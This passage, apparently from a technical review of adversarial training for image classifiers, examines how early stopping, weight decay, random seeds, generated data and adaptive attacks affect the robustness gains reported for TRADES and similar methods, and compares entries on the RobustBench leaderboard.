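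Zhou and colleagues also ran the comparison that *AGKD-BML* lacks, with and without attacking the negative back. Compared with random clean negatives, attacked-back negatives raised the best score under PGD from 62.64% to 63.08% and increased training time from 6.9 to 9.3 hours.

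## How much of a reported gain comes from the added terms?

With matched settings, the divergence term in TRADES raises accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 by 1.0 to 2.2 points and lowers clean accuracy by 1.1 to 2.2 points. Weight decay, an ordinary training setting unrelated to attacks, can change the robust score by almost six points. Many of the gains claimed for attention and distance terms are smaller than that, and the networks being compared usually differ in several settings at once.

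### Stopping at the right time

An adversarially trained network usually becomes less robust if training goes on too long. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) call this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, normally drops once or twice during training. Soon after the first drop, accuracy on attacked test images jumps, then declines for the rest of training, even though the loss on attacked training images keeps falling.

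The next table gives accuracy under PGD at the best moment and at the end of training.

| Dataset | Budget | Best | End | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

Using the test images to choose when to stop training slightly inflates the result. Rice and colleagues therefore also chose the stopping point using 1,000 images held out from the training set. On a ResNet-18 this gave 53.1%, compared with 53.3% when they used the test set. They tried several other remedies for overfitting, including stronger penalties on the weights and two kinds of data augmentation, and none was clearly better than stopping early.

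The TRADES code stops training early, one pass through the training data after the learning rate drops. When Rice and colleagues let training run to the end, the network's accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. If the published TRADES network is compared with adversarial training that ran its full course, the measured gain therefore includes the benefit of early stopping as well as any benefit from the divergence term. With early stopping, plain adversarial training reached 57.7%, compared with the 56.6% reported for TRADES on the same network design and under the same 20-step attack.

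Rice and colleagues, who tested only with PGD, concluded that early stopping could match almost all the recent improvements on adversarial training. In Picot and colleagues' comparison under AutoAttack, the early-stopped network was 7.6 points ahead of the older recipe, but another setting may account for some of that lead.

### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each update, which keeps the weights from growing. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared the settings in about 20 papers and found weight decay values of 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0005. Mądry and colleagues used 0.0002, as did the TRADES code, while Rice and colleagues used 0.0005.

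Pang and colleagues then retrained both methods themselves. These are their AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 for one network (WideResNet-34-10) at 8/255.

| Weight decay | Adversarial training | TRADES | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 48.7% | 50.9% | 2.2 |
| 0.0005 | 52.2% | 53.8% | 1.6 |

Comparing TRADES at 0.0005 with adversarial training at 0.0002 would show a gain of 5.1 points. The opposite mistake, comparing TRADES at 0.0002 with adversarial training at 0.0005, would show TRADES to be 1.3 points worse. The comparison by Rice and colleagues is probably closer to the second case, since they ran the public TRADES code against their own recipe. This may be why plain adversarial training did better.

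At 0.0001, adversarial training scored 46.4% under AutoAttack, 5.8 points lower than at 0.0005. Its clean accuracy stayed between 85.9% and 86.1% at all three values, so comparing clean accuracies alone would not reveal this drop in robustness.

The same list of settings casts some doubt on how much of the gain reported for TLA, the method of Mao and colleagues, comes from its triplet loss. TLA scored 3.4 points higher than the network of Mądry and colleagues under AutoAttack. Both used a weight decay of 0.0002, but according to Pang and colleagues, the older network trained for 200 passes, 100 of them after the first drop in the learning rate, while TLA trained for 80, 30 of them after the drop. TLA therefore had much less time to overfit. It also used batches of 50 images instead of 128.

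### Smaller settings and the training attack

Pang and colleagues changed one setting at a time in plain adversarial training. The table gives the AutoAttack scores.

| Change | Network | Before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser, from SGD to Adam | ResNet-18 | 48.5% → 44.0% |
| Training attack that stops early | ResNet-18 | 48.5% → 46.0–46.6% |
| Gradual increase of the learning rate or budget at the start | ResNet-18 | 48.5% → 48.1–48.5% |
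| Label smoothing of 0.2 | WideResNet-34-10 | 52.2% → 53.0% |
| Smooth activation function (softplus) | WideResNet-34-10 | 52.2% → 52.7% |
| Fixed batch statistics during the training attack | WideResNet-34-10 | 52.2% → 51.9% |
| Network twice as wide | WideResNet-34-10 to 34-20 | 52.2% → 53.3% |

The second row matters most because several methods in this field weaken the training attack. In that row, the program stopped attacking an image soon after the network misclassified it. Clean accuracy rose by three to four points and accuracy under PGD fell by less than one, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell by about two points or more. Testing only with PGD could therefore have made this change look like an improvement. The gap between PGD and AutoAttack scores was far larger for the two-step version of AGKD-BML.

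The gain from label smoothing is less certain. Ma and colleagues found that it raised the PGD score of an adversarially trained network but not the score under their own attack. The tables in *Bag of Tricks* give no spread between runs, so a difference of less than a point could be chance. Pang and colleagues also found that the gain from combining settings is not the sum of their separate gains.

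Another common technique is weight averaging, which means testing the network with a running average of its weights from many updates instead of its final weights. The RobustBench leaderboard lists a network from *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* that scored 62.5% with averaging and 61.6% without.

### How large a difference can chance produce?

Suppose a network classifies 500 of 1,000 attacked test images correctly. The 95% interval around its accuracy p on n images is roughly

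p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.5 and n = 1,000, the square root is 0.0158, so the interval is ±3.1 points. On the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images, the interval is ±1.0 point.

Testing two networks on the same images allows a more precise comparison, because only the images on which they disagree affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose a network with an added term gets 520 of 1,000 images right and the baseline gets 500, with 70 images that only the new network gets right and 50 that only the baseline does. The standard error of the difference is about √120, or 11 images, so the gain is 2.0 points with an interval of ±2.1, and could be zero. With the same proportions on 10,000 images, the interval shrinks to ±0.7 and the gain is clear.

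That calculation accounts for the choice of test images but not for randomness in training. Training starts from random weights and uses the images in random order, so a second run with the same settings gives a slightly different result. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports AutoAttack scores for a small network trained on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD and three random seeds. The scores averaged 46.95%, with a standard deviation of 0.54 points. If that spread is typical, two single runs of the same method can differ by 1.5 points. Averaging five runs of each method would reduce this to about 0.7 points.

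Tuning makes the problem worse. If a designer tries ten values of a coefficient λ that has no effect and reports the best run, the same spread would put that run about 0.8 points above the average, an advantage missing from a baseline that is run only once.

### A fair comparison

A fair test changes only the loss term. The experimenter trains the same network on the same data with the same number of attack steps, once with the term's weight λ at zero and once at its chosen value. Both versions get the same number of tuning runs, and the experimenter uses held-out images to choose when to stop training each version. The experimenter repeats this with several seeds, runs AutoAttack on the whole test set, and adds an attack aimed at what the term acts on, such as the features or the attention scores.

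Papers should report clean accuracy alongside robust accuracy, because an added term can improve one by sacrificing the other. Adversarial training itself already lowers clean accuracy considerably. Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinarily trained ones of the same or a closely related design. The robust networks were on average 7.6 points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images and 8.5 points less on ImageNet.

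The projection method of Singh and colleagues shows why a λ = 0 run is needed. When they added the method to MART, the AutoAttack score of a ResNet-18 rose from 47.5% to 49.1%. But at their chosen λ of 0.001, the formula multiplies the cat's logits in the earlier example of a cat and a neighbouring dog by 0.9992, which changes almost nothing. They tried values from 0.0001 to 0.1 but did not report a result for zero, and they took the baseline results from earlier publications. The 1.6-point gain therefore probably has a cause other than the projection term.

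The reported gain also depends on the attack. On a WideResNet-34-10, the projection method scored 58.4% under PGD, compared with 56.7% for TRADES. Under AutoAttack, TRADES scored higher, with 52.9% compared with 51.3% for the projection method.

### The best scores on RobustBench

RobustBench ranks networks by the lowest accuracy found in any accepted evaluation, which may be lower than the AutoAttack score. As of 2 April 2026, these were the leading CIFAR-10 entries at 8/255, along with the ninth and tenth.

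| Rank | Network | Generated training images | Clean | AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.7% | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| 2 | The same with MeanSparse | 300 million | 93.6% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| 3 | WideResNet-82-8 | 300 million | 93.1% | 71.6% | 71.6% |
| 4 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.3% | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| 5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.3% | 70.7% | 70.7% |
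| 9 | WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.2% | 67.7% | 67.7% |
| 10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.4% | 67.3% | 67.3% |

The first and third entries are from Bartoldson and colleagues. Bunzel noted in July 2026 that the leaderboard's most recent model dated from 2024, so it may not include newer methods.

The second row corrects Bunzel's figure for the most robust model, 75.3%, which comes from AutoAttack alone. *MeanSparse* (2024) takes a trained network and adds an operator that removes small variations in the features around their average. This seemed to improve the leading network by 1.6 points. But an attack adapted to the operator, which computes its gradient through a smooth approximation of it, reduced the score to 73.1%, lower than the same network scored without the operator. The adapted attack also removed the gain in two other cases. A second CIFAR-10 network with the operator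 scored 72.1% under AutoAttack and 68.9% under the adapted attack, while the original network scored 71.1%. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench gives 44.8% under AutoAttack and 42.3% under the adapted attack, while the original network scored 42.7%.

This also affects the ImageNet record. In Bunzel's comparison, a large Swin transformer with the same operator has the highest AutoAttack score at a budget of 4/255, at 62.1%, with 78.8% clean accuracy. Until someone runs the adapted attack on this model, the previous record of 59.6% is the safer figure. The best ImageNet entries rely on large, modern network designs. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examined the 24 highest-ranked models as of February 2025 and found that seven used or built on two designs, Swin and ConvNeXt. Of the 30 ImageNet models that Bunzel counted, 29 used no extra training data.

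Each of the ten leading CIFAR-10 entries is, or contains, a wide residual network trained with 20 to 300 million generated images. Two of them combine a robust network with an ordinary one to recover clean accuracy, which reaches 95.2%.

None of the 98 entries on the list has a title that mentions an attention map. AGKD-BML is not on the list, but its 50.6% would place it 75th. Among related ideas, the angular method AT-HE has the best result, 53.7%, in 62nd place. The triplet loss of Mao and colleagues is 77th with 47.4%, fixed class centres are 81st with 43.5%, and the prototype conformity loss is 96th with 0.3%.

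Penalties on the divergence between clean and attacked outputs do better. The ninth entry on RobustBench uses the revised KL loss of Cui and colleagues. TRADES is 67th with 53.1%, and Singh and colleagues say three more listed methods extend TRADES or are combined with it. At least six entries use such a penalty. The true number is probably higher, because RobustBench lists networks and data but not training losses, and TRADES is a common starting point for new training methods.

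### What more data and computing power buy

The tenth entry, from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, uses the same network design and the same number of generated images as the ninth, so comparing the two gives a rough measure of what a better divergence term adds to a strong recipe. Robust accuracy rises by 0.4 points (42 of the 10,000 test images), and clean accuracy falls by 0.3 points.

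Extra training data can add much more. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* trained a WideResNet-70-16 with and without extra images. On RobustBench, the extra images raised robust accuracy from 57.1% to 65.9% and clean accuracy from 85.3% to 91.1%. In the tests of Rice and colleagues, adding 500,000 automatically labelled images was the only measure that clearly improved on early stopping alone, raising the best accuracy under PGD from 53.3% to 59.8%.

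The quality of generated images seems to matter as well as their number. RobustBench lists three WideResNet-28-10 networks from different papers:

| Paper | Generated images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) | 1 million | 60.7% |
| *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) | 100 million | 63.4% |
| *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) | 20 million | 67.3% |

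The third network used a fifth as many images as the second and scored 3.9 points higher. Other parts of the recipes may also differ, so better images may not explain the whole gain.

Larger networks help too. With 100 million generated images, robust accuracy rose from 58.5% on a small ResNet-18 to 63.4% on a WideResNet-28-10 and 66.1% on a WideResNet-70-16. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang (2024) points to the same two sources of progress, with 50 million additional images on CIFAR-10 and larger networks on ImageNet. Wang describes the computation required for the training attack as the main obstacle to further progress. The gains are also shrinking. The leading network is larger than the fifth-place WideResNet-70-16 and used six times as many generated images, but its robust accuracy is only 3.0 points higher.

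Loss terms add little computation by comparison. With ten attack steps, each training image needs ten forward and backward passes to create the attack and one to update the weights. A term that also needs the clean image's outputs adds a twelfth pass, or about 9%. The attention term of Li, Goodman and colleagues did not measurably lengthen training, although TRADES took about 40% longer in the same tests. A term adds much more computation if it needs its own attacks, as in AGKD-BML.

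Doubling a network's width roughly quadruples the arithmetic. In tests by Pang and colleagues, doubling the width raised the AutoAttack score of adversarial training from 52.2% to 53.3%, while TRADES reached 53.8% on the original network with much less computation. But the wider network increased clean accuracy by 0.9 points, while TRADES reduced it by 2.0.

### Other norms, larger budgets and natural changes

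The AutoAttack results for triplet and attention terms on CIFAR-10 all use an L∞ budget of 8/255, which limits the change to each pixel value. Robustness under this limit does not guarantee robustness under others, such as an L2 limit, which bounds the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. RobustBench sets the L2 limit at 0.5 for CIFAR-10. An attacker could use all of it on a single pixel value, changing that value by 0.5, about 16 times what the L∞ limit allows. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 stays within the L∞ limit but produces an L2 distance of 1.74, far above 0.5.

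*Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench under several norms and reported a worst-case gap of 23.5 points. This figure is only a rough guide because the paper's list of networks contains errors. For example, it lists a robust accuracy of 64.6% for one WideResNet-28-10, while RobustBench lists 60.7%.

Network design affects how well robustness carries over to attacks not seen in training. Singh, Croce and Hein trained ImageNet networks against L∞ attacks and tested them on L1 and L2 attacks. Networks that begin with ordinary convolutional layers did better than networks that begin by cutting the image into patches. The norm also affects how much of a reported gain other factors could explain. In the tests of Rice and colleagues, robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 lowered robust accuracy by 8.2 points under L∞ attacks but by 2.7 under L2 attacks.

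Accuracy under attack falls as the perturbation budget grows, leaving less for any loss term to improve. For the small network trained with ten-step PGD, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports accuracy under AutoAttack of 47.0% at 8/255, 33.3% at 12/255, 22.3% at 16/255 and 11.5% at 32/255, the last barely above the 10% that guessing would give.

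Blur, sensor noise and bad weather also change images, but they aren't designed to fool a network. *RobustBench* (2020) treats them as a different kind of perturbation and collects separate models for them. Bunzel warns that networks may rank differently on corrupted images or on data from a new source than under AutoAttack. Showing that an attention or distance term helps with such images requires testing it on them.
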